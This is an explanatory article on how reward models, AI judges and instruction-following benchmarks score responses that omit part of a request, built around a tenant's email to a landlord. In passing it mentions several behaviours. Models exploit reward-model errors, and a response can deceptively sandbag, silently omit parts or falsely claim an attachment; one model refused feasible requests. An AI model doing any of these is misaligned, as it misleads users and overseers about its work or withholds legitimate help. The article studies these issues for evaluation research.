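# How Reward Models and AI Judges Score Responses That Leave Out Part of a Request

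## Reward models, judges and an example request

Preference judging means deciding which of two or more responses to the same request is better, or scoring each one so they can be ranked. People who build language models constantly need these judgments to compare models and to train them, and they increasingly have other models do the judging. Judging is harder when a request has several parts and a response does most of them well but skips one.

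Take a tenant who asks a chatbot to write an email to a landlord. The email should (1) say that the boiler has been broken since Monday, (2) ask for a repair date, (3) offer Thursday evening or Saturday morning for the visit, and (4) stay under 120 words. Each of these is a requirement, meaning one part of the request that someone can check separately (papers also call it a constraint, a criterion or a rubric item). The list of all four is the request's checklist. Response A reads:

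> Hello, I hope you are well, and I'm sorry to trouble you. The boiler has been broken since Monday, and I would be so grateful if you could tell me what date it can be repaired. I know how hard it can be to find someone at short notice, and I really appreciate your help. With many thanks and warm wishes.

And response B:

> The boiler has been broken since Monday. Tell me the date it will be repaired. I can let someone in on Thursday evening or Saturday morning.

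Response A is friendly and reads well, but it doesn't offer a time for the visit. Response B is almost rude, but it meets all four requirements. Response C is as warm as A and includes all the content, but it runs to 160 words. Response D asks for the date, offers both times and keeps to the length, but it doesn't say how long the boiler has been broken.

| Response | Broken since Monday | Asks for a repair date | Offers the two times | Under 120 words |
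|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | missing | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no, 160 words |
| D | broken, but not since when | yes | yes | yes |

A landlord who receives A has to write back and ask when the tenant will be at home, or guess.

### Where preference labels come from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good email, so developers collect comparisons instead. A preference dataset is a list of requests, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The first labels came from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

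When the same team's contractors evaluated the finished models, they also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, including whether the response satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction. Checking a requirement separately therefore goes back to InstructGPT, although the training signal came from the rankings.

Models later took over part of the labelling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the change to GPT-4-class models, the first to give reasonably consistent feedback on text, and names UltraFeedback as the first prominent preference dataset labelled by a model. Frontier laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mixture of human and machine labels goes into the newest models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues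 (2026) took 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and added labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, for the same pairs. Mixtures of the two could train a better reward model than either source alone, provided that the training procedure also learned how much weight to give each example.

As Lambert points out, the "chosen" response only has to be better than the alternatives shown. A labeler who sees only A and C must pick between an email without visit times and one that is far too long, and the dataset then lists one of them as chosen. Labelers can often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to chosen and rejected before training. The label also doesn't show which quality decided the choice or how much it mattered, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language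 Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a causal ambiguity in each example. Labelers also work in a hurry, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

### How a reward model turns labels into a score

A reward model is trained on preference data to give a response a score, usually one number. Developers typically start from an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs the score, r. The model takes the request and the response together as input.

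To connect scores with labels, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response is exp(r), a little algebra turns that share into

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

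Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not mean that the response met three requirements.

During training, developers compute a loss for each labelled pair, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and the training step raises r_B relative to r_A. After many thousands of pairs, the scores match the labelers' choices, though imperfectly. The reward models that Ouyang's team tested predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned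 from 72% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. They predicted other labelers' preferences 70% of the time.

The scores of 3 and 2 could come from a reward model that simply adds points, giving half a point for each requirement met and 1.5 points for warmth. A gets 1.5 for its three requirements and 1.5 for its tone. B gets 2 for its four requirements and nothing for tone. Under this scheme, A beats B whenever warmth is worth more than one requirement. If each requirement were worth two points instead, B would win by 8 to 7.5. A real reward model is a neural network and need not add points this way, but it still reduces every dimension of quality to one number, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the limits of the Bradley-Terry approach. As a result, someone who sees only A's score of 3 cannot tell that the visit times are missing.

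### How a judge is prompted

Here, a judge is a general language model prompted to score, compare or check responses. It needs no special training for the task. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, treat the model and its prompt together as the evaluator, which is sensible because the same model can give different verdicts under different prompts.

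Researchers use judges in three main ways, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise. In pointwise judging, the judge receives the tenant's request and one email and gives the email a mark, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it receives two emails and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it ranks several emails, such as all four of A to D. A developer can also get a ranking from pairwise judging by running every possible pair (six for four emails) and converting the wins and losses into ratings, much as chess federations do for players.

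A well-known pairwise prompt comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 chatbot test, and Lambert reprints it in full. The model must choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must first give a short explanation, disregard the order and length of the two responses, and finish with a fixed code for the first assistant, the second assistant or a tie. The prompt mentions following instructions first, but it does not tell the model to list them, and it does not specify how to weigh an instruction the response missed against a gain in helpfulness or detail.

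A judge answers a prompt like this with an overall verdict, which is a single score or preference for the whole response, given without a checklist. A reward model's score is also an overall verdict. The alternative is a per-requirement check, in which the judge gives a separate verdict on whether the response meets each requirement. For the landlord email, the judge would receive the request, the four-item checklist and one response, and would return four answers. For A, these should be yes, yes, no, yes.

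Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) test judges on both tasks in *IF-RewardBench*. They turn the separate answers into a score by taking the share of requirements met, which gives A three quarters and B the full mark. They also note that a general language model can do either task with the right prompt, whereas dedicated reward models are suited only to the overall task.

Per-requirement checks also have drawbacks. Somebody has to write the checklist (Wen and colleagues had language models draft theirs and people correct them), and the judge has to get each answer right. Anything not on the list has no effect on the score, so B would not lose points for rudeness under the four checks on the landlord email. Some methods combine a checklist with a comparison. In a prompt that Zeng and colleagues call Metrics, the model first lists what a good response to the particular request should have, and that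 list is added to the comparison prompt. The result is still one preference between two responses, with no record of which items the loser failed.

### What the scores are used for

The most visible use of judges is in benchmarks. A developer runs several models on the same set of requests, a judge scores the responses, and the average scores or win rates become a published ranking. A mistaken verdict on one email hardly affects the ranking, but a consistent bias does, because it raises the score of every model with the habit the judge favours.

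Scores also determine which response a user sees. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n responses, a reward model or judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the underlying model. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the expensive tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on a single answer. He distinguishes best-of-n selection from rejection sampling, which starts the same way but then trains the model further on the highest-scoring responses. If A and B are both among the n emails, the tenant receives only the one that scores higher.

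The third use is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that receive higher rewards. In the InstructGPT work, the model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model that optimises hard against a reward model can exploit the reward model's errors.

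By the checklist, B beats A. B meets every requirement that A meets and one more, so it comes out ahead however one weights the four requirements. Wen and colleagues use this rule to decide which of two responses follows the instructions better. The winner must do at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. The rule can't rank A against C, since each meets a requirement that the other fails. Wen and colleagues also had annotators remove ambiguous pairs, including those in which the losing response had better style or writing quality. They would probably have removed A and B, which keeps their labels clear but means that other tests are needed for cases like this one.

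A has some merit. Most tenants want to stay on good terms with their landlord, and adding a sentence about Thursday and Saturday takes a few seconds if the tenant notices it is missing. But A omits the times the tenant asked for, and charm was not part of the request. Zeng and colleagues report that both people and judges often prefer the more engaging of two responses even when the other one follows the instruction.

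If A wins, the effect depends on how the score is used. A benchmark would rank a model that writes like A above one that writes like B. Best-of-n selection would send the tenant the email without the visit times, even though a complete one was among the candidates. In reinforcement learning, the model would receive a higher reward for the warm, incomplete email than for the blunt, complete one. If that happened over enough requests, training would push the model to favour a pleasant tone over completing the task.

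## What counts as partial compliance

A response partially complies with a request when it meets at least one requirement and fails at least one. If a response scores 1 for each requirement it meets and 0 for each it fails, a partially compliant response to a request with n requirements totals between 1 and n − 1. Responses A, C and D to the landlord request each total 3 out of 4. Response B totals 4, so it complies fully even though it sounds curt.

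If the chatbot replies only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," it scores 1 out of 4, because the reply is shorter than 120 words and so meets the fourth requirement. A short recipe for lentil soup would score the same. Any response can satisfy limits and prohibitions by containing almost nothing, but a refusal isn't partial help just because it is brief. A sensible definition of partial compliance therefore requires the response to meet at least one requirement that a blank page would fail. Under that definition, the refusal and the soup recipe both count as non-compliance.

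Partial compliance describes the whole response. A single requirement can fail in several ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the response attempt the requirement? | Does it partially comply with the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A has no visit times | no | yes |
| Breached limit | C runs to 160 words | a limit applies to any text, so there is nothing to omit | yes |
| Requirement half met | D mentions the broken boiler but not Monday | yes, incompletely | yes |
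| Wrong answer | an email gives Tuesday instead of Monday | yes, with false content | yes, if the rest is right |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | no | no |
| Answer to a different question | instructions for resetting the boiler | no | no |

The repairs differ too. The tenant has to add a sentence to A, cut 40 words from C and correct a day in the email with the wrong date. Labels often don't show these differences. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) labels each requirement yes, partial or no, and uses "no" for both violated and missing requirements. D's first requirement would probably get "partial", while A's missing times and C's extra words would both get "no".

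### Omitted and altered instructions

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) counted omissions separately from instructions a model followed in altered form. Each instruction in their benchmark, IFScale, is to include one exact word in a business report. They took 500 words from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and asked 20 models from seven providers for reports containing 10 of the words, then 20, and so on up to 500, with five runs at each step. A program then searched the reports for the words. The team retried the request when a model refused, returned a bare list or wrote something incoherent, so that the scores would come from actual reports.

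The team counted a required word as omitted if it appeared nowhere in the report, and as modified if the report contained only a close variant, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". GPT-4o modified words almost twice as often as it omitted them when given 50 to include, but omitted about 14 for every one it modified when given 500. All the models omitted far more words than they modified at 500, though the ratio varied widely. The table below shows a selection of the results, with the last column calculated from the ratio.

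| Model | Words included, out of 500 | Omissions per altered word | Omissions as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 7.0 | 87% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 62.8% | 6.3 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 52.1% | 4.1 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 14.3 | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 34.9 | 97% |

Most models wrote coherent reports even when they left out hundreds of required words, according to another model that the team used as a judge. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, which wrote short reports in which roughly every third word had to be a required one.

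The ratios probably overstate omissions somewhat. The program recognised a modification only when the report contained at least the first 80% of the required word. Jaroslawicz and colleagues give "accountable" for "accountability" as an example of a modification, but "accountable" matches only the first nine of the required word's fourteen letters, so the rule, read literally, would count it as an omission. The rule would also count a synonym as an omission. Still, at 500 words even the lowest ratio is about four to one, so it would take a good deal of misclassification to reverse it.

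The absolute numbers date from 2025, and newer models do much better. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, describes an informal rerun from May 2026 in which new models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.

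A request with a dozen parts can still be hard for a model. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions written for AI agents, which average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best model in that study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. The age of the models explains some of the gap, but a constraint in an agent's instructions can also demand much more than including a word. Counting the requirements in a request is therefore meaningful only if people agree on what one requirement is.

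### Splitting a request into requirements

The landlord checklist treats "offer Thursday evening or Saturday morning" as one requirement, but it could just as well be two, one for each time. Response A's score would then fall from 3 out of 4 (75%) to 3 out of 5 (60%), even though the response is the same. If the first requirement were also split into "the boiler is broken" and "since Monday", the checklist would have six items. A would meet four of them (67%) and D would meet five (83%), although the two tied on the original four-item checklist.

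The split also changes the type of failure. On the four-item list, D half meets the first requirement. On the six-item list, it meets "the boiler is broken" in full and omits "since Monday". An email that offers only Thursday evening is a similar case, but a literal reader could take the tenant's "or" to mean that either time would do. The tenant more likely wants to give the landlord a choice, in which case the email omits one of the two options.

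Whether a response complies fully does not depend on how the request is split into requirements, as long as splitting adds no new demands. Response B meets every item whether the checklist has four, five or six. The share of requirements that a partial response meets can change with the split, so readers need the checklist to interpret a score of 75%.

Kutomanov, an independent researcher, tries to remove the problem by making instructions atomic. An atomic instruction has only two possible outcomes and can't be broken down into smaller demands that a model could meet separately. His instructions tell a model to replace one word with another throughout a meaningless text, and a program computes the right answer. He argues that without such a unit, researchers can't separate the number of instructions from the difficulty of each one. However, nobody needs this task done, and real requests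 rarely divide into atomic instructions.

The unit can vary between published checklists. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the request is for two sentences without the letter "e", and one of the three checklist items is whether the text is "grammatically correct with valid word usage". A grammatical sentence containing an invented word would meet half of that item. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), which introduced ComplexBench, reports an average of 4.19 constraints and 4.61 scoring questions per instruction across the benchmark's 1,150 instructions.

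A reasonable rule is to split a requirement wherever a response could miss one part alone and the user would care. "Since Monday" should therefore be a separate item, because a landlord may respond faster to a fault that has lasted several days. It is less clear whether to split the two visit times, because the landlord can still come if one is missing but has to write back if both are.

### Requirements that depend on each other

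All four requirements in the landlord request apply at the same time, and the chatbot can meet or fail each one independently. ComplexBench calls this composition And. In a Chain, a later requirement builds on an earlier one, as when the tenant asks the chatbot to summarise the landlord's last message and then translate the summary into Polish. In a Selection, a condition determines which requirement applies. Requests can nest these types, such as a Chain inside one branch of a Selection. Of ComplexBench's instructions, 475 use only And, and the other 675 contain a Chain, a Selection or both. Wen and colleagues use the same three types in *IF-RewardBench* and add a fourth, Single.

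Selections, where a condition determines what is required, can include requirements that don't apply. Suppose the tenant adds: "If the email is longer than 100 words, put a one-line summary at the top." B has about 30 words, so it needs no summary, but C has 160 and does. A judge using a checklist with the item "has a one-line summary" would wrongly mark B as incomplete. The judge should instead check whether the response did what the condition called for, and by that test B would fail if it added a summary.

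A judge can mark the inapplicable item as met, which gives B 5 out of 5, or remove it, which gives 4 out of 4. Both methods give a complete response 100%, but an email with B's length and A's missing times would score 80% under the first and 75% under the second. If a request had many conditions that didn't apply, the first method would give a poor response a high score for doing nothing, so removing the item is safer. This matters most for agents, whose instructions often contain many "if X, do Y" rules.

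When a request chains steps together, a failure in one step can make a later one impossible. If the chatbot never writes the summary, it has nothing to translate. The tenant lacks both texts, so the response fails two requirements, but a developer looking for the cause would want to record a single fault. According to Kutomanov, ComplexBench takes these dependencies into account when it computes the final score. If the chatbot instead writes a wrong summary and translates it perfectly, the translation step deserves credit in a diagnosis of the model's skills, but the Polish reader still receives wrong information.

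### Conflicting and unstated requirements

Some requests cannot be fully met. If the tenant wants an email under 120 words that quotes a 300-word lease clause in full, every response will break at least one instruction. Partial compliance is then the best possible result, and the score reflects the request more than the model. Wen and colleagues removed instructions with inconsistent constraints from their benchmark for judges, but such conflicts may still account for some of the failures that other tests attribute to models. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) studied requests with up to ten instructions and found that tension between the instructions was an important reason compliance fell as their number grew.

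Many requirements that seem to conflict can both be met. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish constraints that a model overlooks from constraints that it fails to reconcile. Their example of the second kind is a request for a detailed explanation of quantum computing in 200 words, where the answer tends to be too long or too thin. They add a bridging instruction, such as using bullet points for the key details, that makes both demands easier to meet. Together with similar prompts for overlooked constraints, this reduced violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting. So a judge shouldn't excuse a failed requirement just because it was hard to reconcile with another. C, for example, is too long, even though B fits the same content into a quarter of the limit.

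When conflicting requirements come from different people, the model maker's rules may settle which one the model should drop. Under OpenAI's rules, instructions from a developer who builds a product on the model outrank instructions from the product's users. If a property company's chatbot is instructed to keep every email under 80 words, a tenant who asks for 200 won't get them. The response is incomplete by a checklist based on the tenant's request, although the model is behaving as OpenAI intends. A judge that sees the tenant's message but not the company's instruction can't tell this response from an ordinary failure.

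It is harder to decide which unstated requirements count. The tenant never asked for the email to be in a language the landlord reads or to address him directly, but any reader would infer both, and an email that ignored either would be useless. It is less clear whether politeness counts as a fifth requirement. If it does, A meets it and B fails it, so the two emails tie at 4 out of 5, and neither wins under Wen and colleagues' rule for comparing two responses.

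The verdict on A and B therefore depends on who writes the checklist. A checklist author should probably include an unstated requirement only if the response would be plainly unfit for its purpose without it, and should mark it as inferred. B is fit for its purpose because a landlord can easily act on it, but a condolence letter in the same tone would not be.

### Disclosed and silent gaps

Suppose the tenant also asks the chatbot to attach a photo of the boiler's error code, but the chatbot can't attach files. It writes a complete email and adds a note to the tenant: "I can't attach the photo, so please add it before you send this." The response doesn't attempt the fifth requirement, so this is still an omission, but the tenant knows about it. If the chatbot left out the note, the tenant might send the email without the photo. If the email contained the words "see the attached photo" with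 no photo attached, it would mislead both the tenant and the landlord.

A response also partially complies when it declines part of a request for safety reasons. If a tenant asks a chatbot for an email to their landlord that threatens to publish the landlord's home address, the chatbot can write the rest of the email and leave out the threat. Most people would think it should. A judge needs to record the unmet requirement and, separately, whether the model had good reason to decline it. A judge that records only the unmet requirement will give a higher score to an email that includes the threat.

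Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on January 21, 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, when Claude helps with a task "either in full or in part", it should do its best or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging its response", which means deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude need not give its reasons for declining part of a task, "but it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping".

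OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two relevant changes to the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to make responses "more helpful and transparent" around safety boundaries. On August 18, 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its models always follow its rules. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Anthropic writes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". A judge therefore has to check each response for disclosure.

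The main reason to score a disclosed gap above a silent one is that it wastes less of the user's time. The tenant can read the note about the photo in a few seconds and fix the problem at once. With a silent gap, the tenant may discover the problem only when the landlord replies, and by then the repair has been delayed by days. Disclosure also makes the rest of the response more trustworthy, because the tenant doesn't have to compare every line with the original request.

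Disclosing an omission shouldn't earn credit for the missing work, though. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and explained that it could not fit 4,000 required terms into a coherent report. Arize counted these responses as failures, while conceding that the model had a point. If an apology counted as much as the work, a model could skip whatever was difficult and apologise instead. The stated limit could also be false, as it would be if the chatbot claimed that it could not include the two visit times it knew.

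The simplest solution is to mark the requirement as unmet and record separately whether the response accurately disclosed the gap. Among three otherwise equal emails, a judge should prefer the one with the photo, then the one that says the photo is missing, then the one that omits it without saying so.

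## How instruction-following benchmarks score a partly completed request

Most instruction-following benchmarks give each request a checklist, have a program or a judge check the response against it, and combine the verdicts into a score for the model. The rule for combining verdicts determines how much credit a partly completed request gets. Response A, the friendly email without visit times, gets no credit under one common rule and 75% under another.

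### Scoring a single request

Let k be the number of requirements in a request, and let s_j be 1 if the response meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't. An all-or-nothing rule multiplies the verdicts:

score = s_1 × s_2 × ... × s_k

One failure makes the product zero, so B scores 1 and A, C and D score 0, the same as a refusal. The share of requirements met is more forgiving:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_k)/k

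Now B scores 100%, A, C and D score 75%, and the refusal scores 25% for being short.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, considers the all-or-nothing score the relevant one for deployed systems, because in practice every constraint has to hold. That is true when another program reads the output and crashes if a field is missing, but less true for the landlord, who can arrange a repair after reading C or D.

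Weights can reflect such differences. If requirement j has weight w_j, the weighted share is

score = (w_1 s_1 + ... + w_k s_k)/(w_1 + ... + w_k)

Suppose the repair date and the visit times count double, because nobody can arrange the visit without them. The weights then add up to 6, so A loses 2 points and scores 67%, while C and D lose 1 each and score 83%. One of the scores in CFBench, a 2024 benchmark, accounts for priorities by separating primary from secondary requirements. But someone has to set the priorities, and a tenant who must paste the email into a form that cuts off after 120 words would care most about length, which would put C last.

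Credit for near misses also gives A and C different scores. Vasileva's checking programs return a pass or fail and also a value between 0 and 1, so a text of 48 words gets about 0.96 when the target is 50. By the same calculation, C's 160 words against a limit of 120 would get about two thirds of a point. C would total 3.67 out of 4, or 92%, while A would receive nothing for its missing times. But near-miss credit can make a model look much better than it is. When Vasileva asked for texts that never use the same word twice, the average value was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of the responses passed.

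ComplexBench, the benchmark with chained and conditional requests, adjusts the verdicts when one requirement depends on another:

adjusted s_j = s_j × (the verdicts on everything that requirement j depends on, multiplied together)

The landlord's four requirements are independent, so the adjustment doesn't change the scores of A to D. Suppose the tenant also wants the visit times in bold. A contains no times, so a careless checker might see no times in ordinary type and mark the new requirement as met, which would give A 4 out of 5. The adjustment marks that requirement as failed because A has no times to put in bold, which brings A back to 3 out of 5. It also removes the credit for a perfect Polish translation of a wrong summary.

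FollowBench, also from 2024, includes a score for how far a model gets before its first failure. The request starts simple and gains one requirement per level, up to five, and the model writes a new response at each level. If S_l is 1 when the response at level l meets all its requirements, then

consecutive levels = the largest L for which S_1 = S_2 = ... = S_L = 1, or 0 if S_1 = 0

The benchmark averages this number over its requests. A to D are all responses to the complete landlord request, so scoring them can only approximate the procedure, by counting the checklist items each response meets, from the top, before its first failure. A gets 2 because it fails the third item, B gets 4, C gets 3, and D gets 0 because it fails the first. If the checklist were reversed, D would get 3 and C would get 0.

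| Response | All-or-nothing | Share met | Weighted share (date and times double) | Consecutive items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no visit times | 0 | 75% | 67% | 2 |
| B, complete but curt | 1 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| C, too long | 0 | 75% | 83% | 3 |
| D, no "since Monday" | 0 | 75% | 83% | 0 |

### Combining scores over many requests

A benchmark with hundreds of requests needs one more decision. Say that a model meets n_i of the k_i requirements in request i, and that there are m requests. The pooled share puts all the requirements in one pile:

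pooled share = (n_1 + ... + n_m)/(k_1 + ... + k_m)

InFoBench (2024), which breaks each request into yes/no questions, uses this formula and calls the result the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR. The alternative is to compute a share for each request and then average:

averaged share = (n_1/k_1 + ... + n_m/k_m)/m

An all-or-nothing benchmark counts the requests in which the model meets every requirement (n_i = k_i) and divides by m, the number of requests. The three results can differ widely. Suppose a model meets 1 of 2 requirements in one request and 8 of 8 in another.

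| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled share | (1 + 8)/(2 + 8) | 0.90 |
| Averaged share | (1/2 + 8/8)/2 | 0.75 |
| All-or-nothing | (0 + 1)/2 | 0.50 |

Pooling gives the long request four times the weight of the short one. If the model had met 2 of 2 in the short request and 4 of 8 in the long one, the pooled share would drop to 0.60, while the other two scores would stay the same. The pooled share can be lower than the all-or-nothing score. A model that meets 1 of 1 in one request and 0 of 9 in another gets 0.10 pooled and 0.50 all-or-nothing.

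The choice of scoring rule can reverse how models rank. In Vasileva's benchmark, where requests contain between 1 and 12 constraints, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of all constraints and GPT-5.4 Pro met 35.6%, but GPT-5.4 Pro completed 23.2% of the requests in full and Llama completed 12.4%. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on requests with up to five constraints and worse on longer ones, which affect the share of constraints met more because they contain more constraints. It also refused about half of the feasible requests that it failed, and a refusal misses most of the constraints at once. Llama almost never refused, so it got credit for many partly completed requests. A user who needs requests completed in full would be better off with GPT-5.4 Pro.

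### Checking requirements by code

All these formulas start from verdicts, and the cheapest way to get a verdict is to write a program for it. IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) made this approach popular. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. IFEval reports both the share of prompts with every instruction met and the share of individual instructions met. Each figure has a strict version, which uses the response as written, and a loose version, which allows for small additions such as the opening line "Here is your email".

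With such a short list, developers can train models on exactly those 25 types. IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), addresses this by adding 58 new types and keeping separate constraints for training and testing, so a model must handle instructions it hasn't practised to score well.

Checks written in code give the same result every time and can be very precise. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a poem in which the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". A human reader might not have noticed, but the program rejected the response, and the whole task failed under the all-or-nothing rule.

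However, code can check only what a program can test. For the landlord email, a program can count the words reliably. It can search for "Thursday" and "Saturday", but it would also accept "I'm away on Thursday and Saturday". If it checked only length, any short text would score 100%, even one unrelated to the request. Surge AI (2025), a company that sells human-written training data, makes the same complaint about an IFEval prompt for a research proposal on how language changes. The prompt bans commas and the letter "c" and requires at least 250 words, so 250 words of nonsense without either character would pass. Surge AI helped to build a competing benchmark and has an interest in the criticism, but the example is correct. IFEval checks only instructions that a program can verify, so it doesn't check whether the response is a research proposal.

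A program can also accept a response that has the requested form but lacks the content. Vasileva examined responses that had passed a requirement for a certain number of code blocks and found that 82.4% of them contained empty blocks. This is over-crediting, which means marking a requirement as met when it is missing or only partly met.

Programs can also fail responses that should pass. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Vasileva found 5,733 questionable verdicts among 55,962 failures, or about 10%. In almost two thirds of them, the model had followed the instruction and then spoiled the result with a comment. One model wrote an essay without the letter "j", then added a note saying it had avoided the letter "j". Some logic puzzles had several valid solutions, but the program accepted only one. Vasileva corrected many of these problems before the final tests, mainly by having models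 mark where the answer begins and ends. A fixed program scores consistently, but its scores still depend on its author's assumptions about what a good response looks like.

### Checking requirements with a judge

For requirements that no program can check, benchmark makers write a checklist and have a judge use it to score the response. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 conversations, with requests and checklists written by human experts. Some conversations have one long request with at least six instructions, some spread the instructions over several turns, and some put them in the system prompt, which is the text a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. The expert who wrote each request also wrote its checklist of up to 20 yes/no questions, which reduces the risk that the checklist misstates the request. A judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, answers each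 question, and a response passes only if every answer is yes.

In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, sorted by duration, each with the time in a fixed format and a heading in bold, italics and underlining. The response lists eight suitable hikes in the right order, but its headings are only bold, so it meets six of the seven criteria. It scores 86% by share of criteria met, but 0 under the strict all-or-nothing rule, the same as an answer with no hikes.

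Checklists can include requirements that code can't check. In one test, Xu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a model that its knowledge of social media ended in early 2023 and that it should admit this when asked about later trends. The user asked what was popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered confidently, in the right tone and with an emoji. It failed only one of the six checklist items, the one about admitting its limits. A program could detect the emoji, but only a human or AI judge that understood the text could notice the missing admission.

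Checklist scores depend on the choice of judge. When Xu and colleagues had three judges check the same responses, a model's all-or-nothing score varied by about 7 points on average, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Scores also depend on which requests are included. In building AdvancedIF, He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so a model that scores 75% on it doesn't necessarily fail a quarter of ordinary requests.

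### Current scores

Benchmarks from before 2025 are no longer very informative about the best models. According to Xu and colleagues, frontier models score near the ceiling on IFEval. GPT-4, a 2023 model, already reached a DRFR of about 89% on InFoBench. A model can also score high on an old benchmark and still leave a lot of work unfinished. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval and 51.4% on AdvancedIF.

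The highest scores on newer tests are further below the maximum than those on older tests. The table gives the highest all-or-nothing scores in the studies by He and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Vasileva.

| Benchmark | Who or what checks | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | code | 51.0% | Gemma 4 31B |
| AdvancedIF | one judge, checklists by people | 77.9% | GPT-5 |
| ComplexIF, format tasks | code | 48.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
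| ComplexIF, checklist tasks | mostly judges, average of three | 76.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Vasileva's benchmark | code | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 |

Labs have released stronger models since these tests, so the best scores today are probably higher. The IFBench figure is particularly low because Xu and colleagues ran only seven open-weight models on it, all with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on raised the score of one of those models, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6% on ComplexIF's format tasks.

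Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage on ComplexIF's checklist tasks because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if that model had produced a complete response in at least one of eight attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but that can't explain its lead, since the other two judges also ranked it first.

On these checklist tasks, models score much higher on the share of items met than on the all-or-nothing measure. The 14 models met 90.6% of individual items on average, but even the best model met every item in only about three quarters of the tasks. Tasks have 6.8 items on average, so a model that rarely misses an item can still fail many tasks.

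### Predicting the all-or-nothing score

A simple formula describes how such misses add up. Suppose a model meets any one requirement with probability q, and success on one requirement says nothing about success on another. The chance that it meets all k is then q multiplied by itself k times:

P(all k met) = q^k

If q is 90%, the model would complete 66% of requests with four requirements and 35% of those with ten. To complete 90% of the ten-part requests, it would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

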